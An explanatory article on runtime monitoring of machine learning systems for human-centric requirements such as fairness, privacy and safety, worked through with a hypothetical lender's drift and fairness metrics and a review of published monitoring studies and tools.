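# Why runtime monitors for machine learning cover few human-centric requirements, and what covering more would take

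## What is a runtime monitor, and what is a human-centric requirement?

A runtime monitor is software that measures how a machine learning system behaves after its release and raises an alert when that behaviour breaks a requirement. Technical requirements concern how the system itself performs, such as its accuracy or response time. Human-centric requirements concern how the system treats or affects people, and include fairness, privacy, safety and well-being. Most monitors track technical requirements. In *Runtime Monitoring of Human-centric Requirements in Machine Learning Components*, Naveed (2023) found few monitors that track human-centric requirements, and each of them handled only one.

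A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on three-year personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, existing debts, time in the current job and the amount requested to estimate the probability of repayment. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.8 or higher. Its engineers trained the model on past loans. The application form also records sex and age, which the model does not use.

### Why tests before release fall short

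Before release, the engineers can set some old loans aside, run the model on them and count how often its predictions match what the borrowers did. A good result holds for applicants who resemble the old ones. Later, a large local employer might close, and people with ten years in the same job might start to default. Or somebody might change the application form so that incomes arrive as monthly figures instead of yearly ones. The model still returns a number between 0 and 1 for every applicant, and no error message appears. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such failures as silent because the service stays up and its answers look valid while accuracy or fairness gets worse. *Towards Runtime Monitoring for Responsible Machine Learning using Model-driven Engineering* (Naveed,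 Grundy and colleagues, 2024) gives the real example of the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed the conditions in which existing models worked and made their predictions markedly less accurate.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same argument, mainly about generative AI. It points out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. It adds that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. This matters a great deal for chatbots but hardly at all for the lender, whose model always gives the same application the same score.

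A test also covers only requirements somebody wrote down beforehand. Naveed argues that nobody can fully specify the goals of a machine learning component, and that users' requirements change after release.

The survey in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) suggests that problems after release are common. Its figures imply that about three quarters of the respondents who monitored their systems had encountered problems at runtime, compared with about half of those who did not. Part of this gap is probably because monitors reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a team may also install a monitor because it has already had problems.

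### The monitoring loop

Each time the model scores an application, the lender's software stores a record: the fields on the form, the score, the decision and the time. The monitor reads these records and computes a metric, a number that stands for a requirement. Say the requirement is that applicants' incomes stay close to those in the training data. A common metric for this is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants now in each income band, $a_i$, with the share in the training data, $e_i$:

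$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose that low, middle and high earners made up 30%, 50% and 20% of the training data, but 45%, 42% and 13% of this month's applicants. The three bands contribute 0.061, 0.014 and 0.030 to the index, for a total of 0.105. The monitor raises an alert when the index exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, the engineers get an email. In their 2024 paper, Naveed and colleagues chose 0.1 for a demonstration monitor of this type, which ran every hour on a single input, the person's education.

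The engineers must also choose the period over which the monitor computes. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for monitoring fairness, gives a minimal example of a monitor that counts how often an event occurred in the last sixty seconds and divides by the number of records in that time. It refreshes the result every ten seconds and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 0.1. Sixty seconds might suit a busy website, but for a lender with forty applications a day, even daily figures would swing by chance, and a yearly average would hide a bad month.

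Engineers use "drift" for changes over time like those the stability index measures. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the applicants' incomes. Prediction drift is a change in the model's scores. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when applicants with the same income and debts as before repay less often. The stored records are enough to compute data drift and prediction drift, but checking directly for concept drift requires knowing who repaid. A high index does not establish harm, because the lender may have advertised in a poorer district and the model may score the new applicants well.

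The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues divides monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond). Automation is strongest in detection and alerting, while people still do most of the work of choosing metrics beforehand and finding causes afterwards. A response might be to repair the data, retrain the model or go back to an older version. The review rightly doesn't count an alert alone as a response, because a lender's model, for example, will keep approving and refusing loans as before until an engineer acts on the alert.

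### Testing, auditing and enforcement

A monitor works from a single run of events, in the order they happen, whereas engineers can repeat a test on a fixed dataset as often as they like. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, draw this contrast for fairness and add that a system's past decisions can change its future data. If the lender turns down most applicants from one district, for example, people there may stop applying.

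In an audit, people examine the records of a past period, often as outsiders and at long intervals. An average over the whole period can hide a pattern within it. For example, Baumeister and colleagues ran FairMon on the content decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a European Union database for December 2025. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English content, but for German content it often fell below 80% and rose to nearly 100% at weekends. The researchers used stored records, so this was itself a kind of audit, but it tracked changes over time in as much detail as a monitor would.

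Enforcement goes further than either, because the software changes or blocks an output. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) formally distinguishes a detection monitor, which detects that a program's behaviour violates a property, from an enforcer, which turns the invalid behaviour into valid behaviour. Some researchers call such an enforcer a shield. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) distinguishes shields from older methods that modify a decision-maker once, before deployment. If women's approval rate fell behind men's, the lender's monitor would send an email, whereas a shield could turn the next woman's refusal into an approval.

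Cano and colleagues show how drastic enforcement can be with an enforcer for a sequence of coin tosses. It outputs heads whenever the share of heads so far is at or below the target, and tails otherwise, regardless of how the coin landed. Applied to loans, that rule would meet its target approval rate without using any information about the applicants, which is why they look for enforcers that intervene as little as possible. Commercial products often combine monitoring and enforcement. Many monitoring tools for language models include guardrails, which immediately block or mask forbidden output.

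Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of a system in use, including field studies in which researchers observe people working with it. That definition also covers audits of live systems. Naveed's group uses the term more narrowly, for software that computes metrics and raises alerts. The difference matters for human-centric requirements because a field study may assess some that software cannot.

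### Which requirements count as human-centric?

Naveed explains the idea with an imaginary company that delivers parcels by drone. The drones could neglect poor neighbourhoods where the houses stand close together (fairness), film people's homes (privacy) or frighten a crowd by flying through it at speed (safety). The company could also make customers accept a fixed delivery slot (self-direction), rush deliveries (pleasure) or charge opaque prices (honesty). All of this could happen even if the drones found the right address every time. Without a monitor, the company would learn of these problems mainly from complaints.

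No settled list of these requirements exists, even within one research group. The table compares the list in Naveed's 2023 abstract with two lists from the 2024 paper.

| Requirement | Naveed, 2023 | Naveed and colleagues, 2024, abstract | Naveed and colleagues, 2024, introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparency | yes | yes | yes |
| Human values | yes | yes | |
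| Well-being | yes | | yes |
| Explainability | yes | | |
| Safety | | yes | yes |
| Accessibility | | yes | yes |
| Trust | | | yes |
| Sustainability | | | yes |

All three lists give only examples, so a requirement missing from one may still count as human-centric. The 2023 abstract, for instance, leaves safety and trust out of its list, but a few lines later names both among the human-centric requirements that existing monitors typically handle. Still, only three of the ten entries appear in all three lists, so anyone who wants to say what share of human-centric requirements monitors cover must first choose a list.

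Related terms overlap with "human-centric". In the 2024 paper, Naveed and colleagues define "responsible" machine learning as machine learning that meets human-centric requirements, which makes the two terms nearly interchangeable. They list trust as one such requirement, but the European Union guidelines they cite as a framework for responsible AI use "trustworthy AI" as the name for the whole set. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem with engineering terms in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. They collected 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, found different names for the same quality, and sorted the collection into 80 groups. They later dropped trustworthiness from their model because they judged it a composite of other qualities.

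Safety also has different meanings in different papers. In Naveed's 2023 paper, it means keeping a system within set limits so that it does not harm users or the environment. In the 2026 review, it concerns harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour by the model, such as insults from a chatbot.

The line between technical and human-centric requirements is also blurred. Drift is a technical matter, but it can worsen a model's treatment of one group or weaken its defences against privacy attacks. Lewis and colleagues also distinguish qualities that engineers can test on the machine learning component alone from those that exist only in the system as a whole. For example, whether a loan applicant feels respected depends on the refusal letter and the telephone staff as well as the model's score.

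### From a value to a threshold

Before a monitor can check a value such as fairness, somebody has to translate the value into something the monitor can compute. The 2024 paper by Naveed and colleagues gives a complete example of this translation for a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The requirement is that the model must be fair with respect to sex, which is a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic that should not lead to unfair treatment. The metric is the gap between men and women in the share who get the favourable prediction, and the threshold is 0.1. The data are the model's predictions and the column that records sex. The monitor computes the gap once a day and emails a developer if it crosses the threshold.

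The lender could copy this almost unchanged. If it approved 62% of men and 50% of women, the gap would be 0.12 and the monitor would raise an alert. The last step is short in a suitable language. Baumeister and colleagues write a fairness requirement as a formula, then reverse the inequality to get the monitor's one-line alarm condition.

Most of the moral decisions are made in the earlier steps. A gap in approvals does not measure whether the refused women would have repaid, and a lender with a gap of 0.09 passes. In the 2024 paper's scheme, a machine learning expert makes these choices. In workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, participants still asked how to set baselines and thresholds at all, even for checking whether a system works as intended, where one would expect the answers to be easier.

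### What the lender's monitor can and cannot observe

At the moment of decision, the monitor has the application, the score, the decision, and the applicant's sex and age. These are enough to measure data drift, prediction drift and the gap in approvals.

Measuring accuracy requires ground truth labels, the outcomes that the model tried to predict. When a model predicts clicks on a button, the labels arrive almost at once. For credit scoring, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud detection. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaMIR*, a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, that a newly deployed credit model starts with no labels. The first labels to arrive can also be misleading, because the recent loans that have already ended are those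 that customers repaid or defaulted on early. A monitor that counts only finished loans therefore gives both groups too much weight.

Other labels never become available. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a decision-maker observes every applicant but learns the outcome only for those it accepts. If the lender's model wrongly refuses a group of reliable people, the repayment data contain no evidence of the mistake. Corrective action can also remove labels, because staff who reschedule a struggling borrower's debt may prevent the default that the model predicted.

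When labels are missing, engineers use a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of one they cannot observe directly. Naveed planned to explore drift in inputs and predictions as a proxy when fairness is hard to observe, but drift is a weak proxy. Suppose that half the applicants are women and the model approves 60% of each sex. If approvals then rise to 70% for men and fall to 50% for women, the overall rate is still 60%, and a monitor that tracks only the overall rate raises no alert. The lender could catch this change by computing approvals by sex, which requires no labels. It would still need labels to check a fairness requirement about errors, such as how often the model refuses people who would have repaid.

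The applicant's sense of being respected never appears in the data. The 2024 paper names pleasure, trust and autonomy as requirements that need proxies for this reason. The lender could ask applicants directly, but a participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The lender could count complaints instead, but a fall in complaints may mean either that it treats applicants better or that it has made the complaints form harder to find.

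## Which human-centric requirements do existing monitors cover?

In 2024, Naveed and colleagues repeated the claim from Naveed's 2023 paper that few monitors track human-centric requirements, and that those that do track only one each. They cited 14 works that monitor such requirements: four on fairness, four on safety, four on trust, and two on privacy and resistance to attacks. They added that commercial products ignore every human-centric requirement except fairness and explainability (the reasons for a model's predictions). So even by their account, existing monitors cover more than fairness, safety and trust.

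The group has since published two much larger reviews of monitoring. Both support the claim that coverage is narrow, but the first also shows that "only one each" is too strong. Five researchers co-wrote all three papers, so the reviews are not an independent check, but the first lists how it classified each source, so readers can check the group's summaries against its data.

### The 2025 review

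Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Their search of four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results returned 9,147 hits. They removed duplicates, screened the rest against a list of criteria and followed citations to find sources the search had missed. Of the sources they kept, 100 are formal literature, such as conference and journal papers, and 36 are "gray" literature, which includes preprints, theses, company websites and tool documentation.

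The selection criteria limit what the review can show. The researchers left out language models and other foundation models, so the review contains almost nothing about chatbots. They also left out papers that present only a new method for detecting drift, and papers about adapting a system to fix problems at runtime. The search ended in early 2025.

Eight of the review's 136 sources (6%) named ensuring fairness as a goal of monitoring. One of the review's tables lists fairness at 3.3%, but this is a share of all the goals recorded rather than of sources. There were about 240 goals because many sources had several.

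| Goal | Sources | Share of all goals | Share of all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect worse model performance | 45 | 18.8% | 33% |
| Ensure safe and reliable operation | 27 | 11.3% | 20% |
| Ensure fairness | 8 | 3.3% | 6% |
| Ensure trustworthiness | 3 | 1.3% | 2% |
| Ensure privacy | 3 | 1.3% | 2% |

Stated goals also only loosely indicate what monitors compute. The goal "safe and reliable operation" combines a human-centric requirement with a technical one, and the review lists no safety technique for 11 of the 27 sources with that goal. A page about IBM's Watson Studio gives privacy as a goal, but the review lists no privacy metric for it. Conversely, 16 sources have a fairness metric, but only half of them name fairness as a goal.

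A better guide is the review's table of techniques and metrics for "responsible" machine learning, which gives the sources for each one. Sorting that table by source produces these counts:

| Requirement | Sources | Formal | Gray | Sources with no other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 21 | 19 | 2 | 20 |
| Fairness | 16 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Trust | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
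| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to 60, but some sources appear in more than one row, so there are 50 different sources, or 37% of those in the review. That is more than "few" suggests, but technical requirements still get more attention. The review's table lists more than 70 sources for data drift alone, including 29 of the 36 gray ones.

The imbalance among the human-centric requirements is larger. Safety, fairness and interpretability account for 52 of the 60 entries. Only one source covers sustainability. In it, Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri (2024) discuss monitoring from an AI ethics perspective and suggest tracking energy efficiency, carbon footprint and electronic waste. Naveed and colleagues class the paper as conceptual, so it is weak evidence that anybody has built such a monitor.

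Together, the group's three earlier lists of examples contained ten human-centric requirements. Six of them have at least one source here, if interpretability counts as explainability. Accessibility, well-being and human values have none, and neither does transparency unless explanations of predictions count towards it. The closest measures to well-being are user satisfaction and session length, which the review lists in a different table as business metrics. Session length would be a poor measure of well-being, since an app can hold people's attention without doing them any good.

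### Are explanations a human-centric requirement?

The review describes interpretability monitoring as less common than fairness monitoring, and its recommendations say that aspects other than fairness and safety are often neglected. Yet its table lists 15 sources for interpretability and 16 for fairness. Coverage may be broader than the review suggests, depending on what the 15 interpretability monitors are for.

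Eleven of them use SHAP scores, which estimate how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. A monitor can compute these scores for recent predictions and compare them with earlier ones. If the lender's model shifted from relying mainly on income to relying mainly on time in the current job, the scores would change and the engineers could investigate.

That is useful to engineers, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it. It is also close to ordinary drift monitoring. Eight of the 15 sources also appear in the review's data drift table because of the same kind of scores. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues use the category "feature attribution drift" instead of interpretability. They define this drift as a change in which inputs drive the predictions.

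The 2025 review classifies Google's and Microsoft's monitoring services differently, although for both it lists metrics that track how much each input contributes to the predictions. It counts Google's Vertex AI as monitoring interpretability because of its SHAP scores, but counts Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, which uses a metric for comparing rankings, only under drift.

It seems fairest to count these monitors as human-centric only when someone uses the explanations to check how the system treats people. The review doesn't record whether anyone does this, so it makes sense to check whether the conclusions hold with and without these monitors.

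### Monitors that combine requirements

Eight of the 50 sources appear under more than one requirement. Six of these combine fairness with interpretability:

- Two papers describe parts of Amazon's SageMaker platform, called Model Monitor and Clarify.
- FairCanary is a research monitor from 2022 whose makers wanted to explain unfairness as well as detect it.
- A 2020 guide from the company Arthur AI explains how to build a monitoring system for a business.
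- COMPLAI, a 2023 framework for assessing models from the outside, also computes a trust score.
- The conceptual paper by Kemell and colleagues also covers sustainability.

The other two are a prototype that monitors fairness and privacy, from the group's own 2024 paper, and a 2021 proposal by Javadi and colleagues for detecting misuse of AI services. The review lists the 2021 proposal under privacy and safety.

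Of the 50 sources, 42 (84%) handle a single requirement. Excluding interpretability leaves 41 sources, of which only four combine requirements: COMPLAI, the conceptual paper, the group's prototype and the misuse proposal. The share with a single requirement rises to 90%. Under either count, "one at a time" describes most sources but not all.

The 2024 paper by Naveed and colleagues was too strict, by the group's later standards, about which requirements a monitor covers. It cited SageMaker Model Monitor as an example of work on a single requirement, but the group's 2025 review lists the tool under two. The review also lists FairCanary and SageMaker Clarify under two requirements each, though the 2024 paper cited them only as fairness monitors.

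No source in the 2025 review appears under both fairness and safety, although these two requirements have the most sources. This may be because they often apply to different systems. The titles of the safety sources mention automated driving, a drone's emergency landing, an aircraft taxiing and a robot's perception of people, whereas fairness metrics compare groups of people who receive decisions, such as loan applicants. The gap matters for systems that can be both unsafe and unfair, such as the imaginary delivery drones.

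The small counts are somewhat uncertain. After a trial on nine sources with her co-authors, the first author extracted the data from the remaining sources herself, so one person's judgment could double or halve a category with three or four entries. The group has also changed how it classifies some monitors. In 2024 it cited DaQL, a data quality checker, as a trust monitor, but the 2025 review lists it under data quality instead. MoDALAS, a system for assuring the behaviour of autonomous vehicles and robots, was another of the four trust examples in 2024, but the 2025 review lists it under no human-centric requirement.

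Monitors that don't address human-centric requirements are often narrow too. Only 17 of the 136 sources presented covering several aspects of a system, including technical ones, as a benefit. Those 17 include five of the eight sources that combine human-centric requirements, which suggests that people who combine them tend to have set out to build a general monitoring system.

### Systems in production, including generative AI

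Unlike the earlier review, the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers how people monitor systems in real use. It included a monitoring method only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of a real deployment. Tests on benchmark data alone were not enough. The search returned 7,186 results, which were narrowed to 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 gray. Tool websites make up 39 of the sources. Generative AI, which the earlier review had excluded, features in 50.

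The researchers sorted what these sources monitor into 15 properties. Two of them, "fairness and bias" and "safety", are plainly human-centric. Three more touch on people less directly:

- "Compliance and governance" includes accountability for what a system does.
- "Business and application impact" includes outcomes for users.
- "Reasoning and alignment" includes whether a person can follow the reasoning that a model writes out.

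The other ten are technical or concern the quality of outputs, such as data quality, the relevance of generated text and the completion of tasks by AI agents. Privacy, trust, sustainability, accessibility and well-being have no entry. Privacy comes up elsewhere in the review as an obstacle to monitoring. Ten sources report that monitoring can break privacy rules, for instance by sending users' data to an outside service.

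Safety is among the four most frequently monitored properties, along with operational performance (such as speed and error rates), input drift and prediction drift. Fairness is monitored noticeably less often, and compliance and reasoning less often still. The rarest property is a technical one, concept drift, which is monitored in only two sources. The rare monitoring of some human-centric properties therefore doesn't prove that developers care only about technical matters, since some technical properties are hard to monitor too.

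The review also sorts monitoring by the part of the system it observes, from the preparation of data to the application that people use. It places fairness and safety at the "inference layer", where the model turns an input into an output. A monitor there could compare the lender's scores for men and women, but it would miss a refusal letter that only some applicants can understand. The application layer, where that problem would appear, gets less attention than the inference layer. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four.

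Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring for responsible AI focuses mainly on fairness and safety. Four of their sources describe gaps in this monitoring as a challenge, while 17 offer something that addresses it. The count of 17 could overstate coverage, because the researchers counted a challenge as addressed if a source dealt with any part of it, so a filter for insulting text is enough. They suggest that few sources report the challenge because people may think about monitoring too narrowly, which seems right, since a team that never planned to monitor accessibility will not report trouble doing so.

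Differences between the two reviews don't reliably show how coverage changed over time. The first review includes three sources on privacy and the second has no privacy category, but all three sources were academic papers, and the second review accepted academic methods only with evidence of practical use. The safety categories aren't comparable either, because the first review's safety sources are mostly about vehicles and robots, not chatbots.

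The second search could also miss relevant work because it required a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network" in the title. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, a 2023 paper by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues that the first review includes, has no such term. The main search could not have found it, though the search through citations might have.

Neither review measures how many organisations run each kind of monitor. A paper about SageMaker counts as much as one about a laboratory prototype, although a commercial platform may have thousands of users. The tool websites in the 2026 review show that a feature is for sale, but most offer no formal evaluation.

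### What the tools offer

The 2025 review compares 46 monitoring tools and marks those that support responsible machine learning. It is based on the tools' websites and documentation as they stood between April and July 2025, and vendors may have added or dropped features since.

| Type of tool | Tools compared | With responsible machine learning features | Examples with such features |
|---|---|---|---|
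| Cloud provider | 6 | 2 | Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI |
| Enterprise software | 16 | more than half | Arthur AI, Censius, IBM Watson |
| Open source | 24 | 3 | Alibi Detect, Evidently, Explanation Space |

The figure for open-source tools is low partly because the researchers included tools that weren't made for machine learning. Grafana draws dashboards for any kind of data, and Docker Stats reports how much memory and processing power a program uses, so neither would be expected to include a fairness metric. The share is higher among open-source tools made for machine learning, but still well below that of the enterprise products.

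A mark in the table can also stand for very different features. The review lists six fairness metrics for IBM's Watson Studio, including the gap between groups in favourable predictions and several comparisons of error rates, but only SHAP scores for Vertex AI. Arthur AI's guide is the only company page with metrics for both fairness and interpretability. H2O.ai, Mona and Superwise are also marked, but the review's table of metrics has no entries for them, so it is unclear what their features measure.

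That table lists no company pages under safety, privacy, trust or sustainability. This supports what the group wrote about commercial products in 2024, at least for tools that monitor conventional models.

Generative AI, by contrast, has dedicated safety products. The 60 tools in the 2026 review include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, models that check text for harmful content. Naveed and colleagues cite both as examples of safety monitoring. For fairness they cite SageMaker Clarify, Censius and the general software-monitoring platform Dynatrace. However, the review sorts its tools by system layer, and a tool can span many layers without covering many requirements. Arize AI and Dynatrace are among the five tools that span the most layers, with four each, but a tool could follow a request through all four and measure only speed and errors.

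Some of the requirements that monitoring products rarely cover already have metrics. For the prototype in their 2024 paper, Naveed and colleagues took fairness metrics from one free IBM library and privacy metrics from another. Neither library is among the 46 tools in the 2025 comparison. The lender could therefore buy a monitor for fairness and changes in the model's reasons, and its engineers could add a privacy metric themselves. For accessibility or well-being, they would first have to work out what to measure.

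## How does a fairness monitor work?

A fairness monitor compares how a system treats different groups of people. For the lender, it keeps a running count of applications and approvals for men and for women. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on which rates the engineers compare and how often they check them.

### Choosing a metric

The simplest metric is the statistical parity difference, also known as the demographic parity difference. Naveed and colleagues used it in their 2024 prototype. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $G$ for the applicant's group, it is

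$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{man}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{woman})$$

This metric needs no ground truth labels.

Equalized odds compares the model's errors instead. Let $Y=1$ for people who repay, or would repay if they got the loan, and $Y=0$ for the rest. The criterion has two parts:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{man},\,Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{woman},\,Y=1)\right| \le \epsilon$$

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{man},\,Y=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=\text{woman},\,Y=0)\right| \le \epsilon$$

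Among people who would repay, men and women must have nearly the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among people who would default. The first part alone is called equal opportunity. Checking either part requires the ground truth label $Y$. The lender waits up to three years for the labels of approved applicants and never gets labels for refused ones, so it cannot compute either part directly.

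A difference between two rates can look small when both rates are low. If the lender approved 10% of men and 2% of women, the statistical parity difference would be 0.08, under a threshold of 0.1, even though men would be five times as likely to get a loan. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) can also compute the ratio of the two rates, known as disparate impact, which would reveal the fivefold gap.

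Statistical parity also ignores legitimate reasons for a gap. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that can appear unfair as a whole even if every department is fair, because men and women apply to different departments. Conditional statistical parity deals with this by comparing only people who share some legitimate factor, such as the department. The lender could compare men and women who ask for similar amounts. Comparing people with equal time in their current job would be more doubtful, since women who took parental leave may have less of it. Somebody has to settle such questions before the monitor runs, and choose between criteria that can conflict.

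### Is a gap of 0.09 really below 0.1?

Suppose the lender has received 1,000 applications, which takes 25 days at forty a day. It approved 280 of 700 men (40%) and 93 of 300 women (31%). The gap is 0.09, so a monitor that only compares the gap with a threshold of 0.1 raises no alert.

Another 1,000 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap, even with the same model. The standard error measures how much the gap varies by chance:

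$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times 0.60}{700}+\frac{0.31\times 0.69}{300}} \approx 0.032$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.03 to 0.15. The threshold of 0.1 lies inside this interval, so the data are consistent with both a model that meets the requirement and one that breaks it. A careful monitor would raise an alert only if the whole interval were above the threshold, report that the requirement is met only if the whole interval were below it, and otherwise keep collecting data.

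How long that takes depends on how close the true gap is to the threshold. If the true gap is 0.09, the lender needs roughly 40,000 applications to show that it is below 0.1, which would take nearly three years. If the true gap is 0.03, about 900 applications are enough.

The interval matters only for some readings of the requirement. Cano and colleagues, who model decisions as coin tosses, distinguish three things that "fairness" can refer to:

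- Outcome fairness is the share of heads so far.
- Bias fairness is the average, over all tosses so far, of the coin's probability of heads.
- Current fairness is the probability of heads on the latest toss.

The monitor can calculate outcome fairness by counting, without an estimate. If the requirement concerns what happened to these 1,000 people, the gap is exactly 0.09 and the lender has met the requirement. The interval is used to judge whether the model tends to treat women worse. A requirement that the model "must be fair with respect to sex" could refer to either the actual outcomes or the model's tendency.

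The average chance of approval, the current chance, and the share of applicants actually approved can differ a lot after the model is updated. If women's chance of approval was 20% for the first hundred applicants and 40% for the next hundred, the average chance is 30%, the current chance is 40%, and the share actually approved might be 28%.

### Checking after every decision

A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, which is tolerable for a single check. But if the lender computes a new gap from each month's applications, the chance that at least one of twelve intervals misses is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If the monitor instead adds each new decision to a running total, the risk still rises with each check, but more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data.

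Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A monitor is pointwise sound if, at any given time, its interval has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value. It is uniformly sound if, with 95% probability, every interval it ever produces contains the true value.

They prove that the first guarantee does not imply the second, using a fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The pointwise interval allows the total after $t$ tosses to stray from zero by at most a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{t}$. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classic result on random sums, implies that the total will now and then stray by about $\sqrt{2t \ln\ln t}$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{t}$. The interval is therefore certain to miss the true value at some point. At 95% confidence, the proof relies on runs of more than $10^{17}$ tosses, so the calculation for twelve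 months is a better guide to the lender's risk.

To get the second guarantee, a monitor has to divide its permitted error among all the checks it will ever make. A simple method gives check number $t$ a share proportional to $1/t^2$, so the shares add up to 5% even over an endless run. A tighter method called stitching groups the checks into longer and longer blocks and divides the error among the blocks.

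For a group with $n$ decisions and a permitted error $\delta$, Cano and colleagues give these margins around the observed approval rate:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{one check}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{all checks}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\ln\left(\pi\ln(n)/\sqrt{6}\right)+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

The lender can allow an error of 2.5% for each sex, or 5% in total, and add the two margins:

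| Method | Margin for men | Margin for women | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, one check | | | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Cano and colleagues, one check | 0.056 | 0.085 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Cano and colleagues, all checks | 0.117 | 0.175 | −0.20 to 0.38 |

The second interval is wider than the first because it holds for any approval rate and any number of applicants, whereas the first uses an approximation that works best with large samples. The third interval is so wide that the lender could not rule out a gap in women's favour. If the true gap were 0.3, the lender would need roughly 2,200 applications, or eight weeks' worth, before the whole interval lay above the threshold. A lender that checks once a month could split the allowed error among those few checks and get a narrower interval.

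### Monitors for systems that stay the same

These formulas treat each group's applications as repeated tosses of one coin. Henzinger and colleagues also model systems with more structure as Markov chains, which move between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. One application might pass through the states "a woman applies", "approved" and "repaid". The monitor estimates the unknown probabilities from the order of events.

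The monitor estimates the approval gap by pairing decisions about men with decisions about women. It scores each pair 1 if only the man got a loan, −1 if only the woman did, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all pairs. An earlier method, by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), computes a separate interval for each rate and combines them, so the errors add up. Estimating the whole formula at once, as the monitor does, gives much narrower intervals when the formula has many terms.

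Pairing would not help the lender yet, because its 300 women allow only 300 pairs and leave 400 men unpaired. The one-check margin for the gap would be 0.157 with pairing, compared with 0.141 from separate intervals. With 500 applicants of each sex, pairing would give a slightly smaller margin than separate intervals (0.12 compared with 0.13).

The method assumes that the probabilities never change, every state keeps recurring and the monitor can observe every state. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on a simulated lender and a simulated college. The intervals centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 54 microseconds on a 2017 laptop. The tests used only pointwise guarantees, so the evidence for the uniform versions consists of proofs and a comparison of their margins for a fair coin.

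The results are much worse when the monitor cannot observe every state. Suppose the lender's approvals depend on a credit policy that switches between strict and lenient every few years, and the monitor has no record of the switches. During a strict period, it would collect plenty of data and estimate the wrong long-run rate with high confidence. To prevent this, Henzinger and colleagues require an upper bound on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the system's behavior. They also assume the system has already been running for a long time.

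They tested this version using a lending model with 171 hidden states and a bound of about 170,000 steps. After about 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate had nearly settled, but its interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculate that reducing the margin for demographic parity from 1 to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations. At a million a day, that would take more than 2,700 years.

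Much of the problem came from a pessimistic bound, because the margin grows with the square root of the bound. In a second test on a toy system, replacing a bound of 205 steps with one of 7.45 made the intervals about five times narrower. But a lender is unlikely to have a tight bound, because the bound depends on parts of the system that the monitor cannot observe.

### When decisions change the applicants

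A lender's decisions also affect its future applicants, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this situation. It measures the current difference between two groups' average credit scores, which is a consequence of lending, rather than loan approvals.

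A plain average of all the scores observed so far would mix old conditions with new ones. The monitor avoids this by correcting for the changes it knows about. Let $x_s$ be the score of the $s$-th applicant from a group, and $C_s$ the total change in the group's average caused by all the loan decisions before that applicant's. The estimate of the present average is

$$\frac{(x_1-C_1)+(x_2-C_2)+\dots+(x_t-C_t)}{t}+C_t$$

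The first part subtracts from each score the changes that came before it, so that every observation becomes an estimate of the group's original average. The second part adds all the changes back to estimate the group's current average. The monitor does this for each group, puts a margin around each estimate and subtracts one group's interval from the other's. Its guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it applies to each moment separately and not to the whole run at once.

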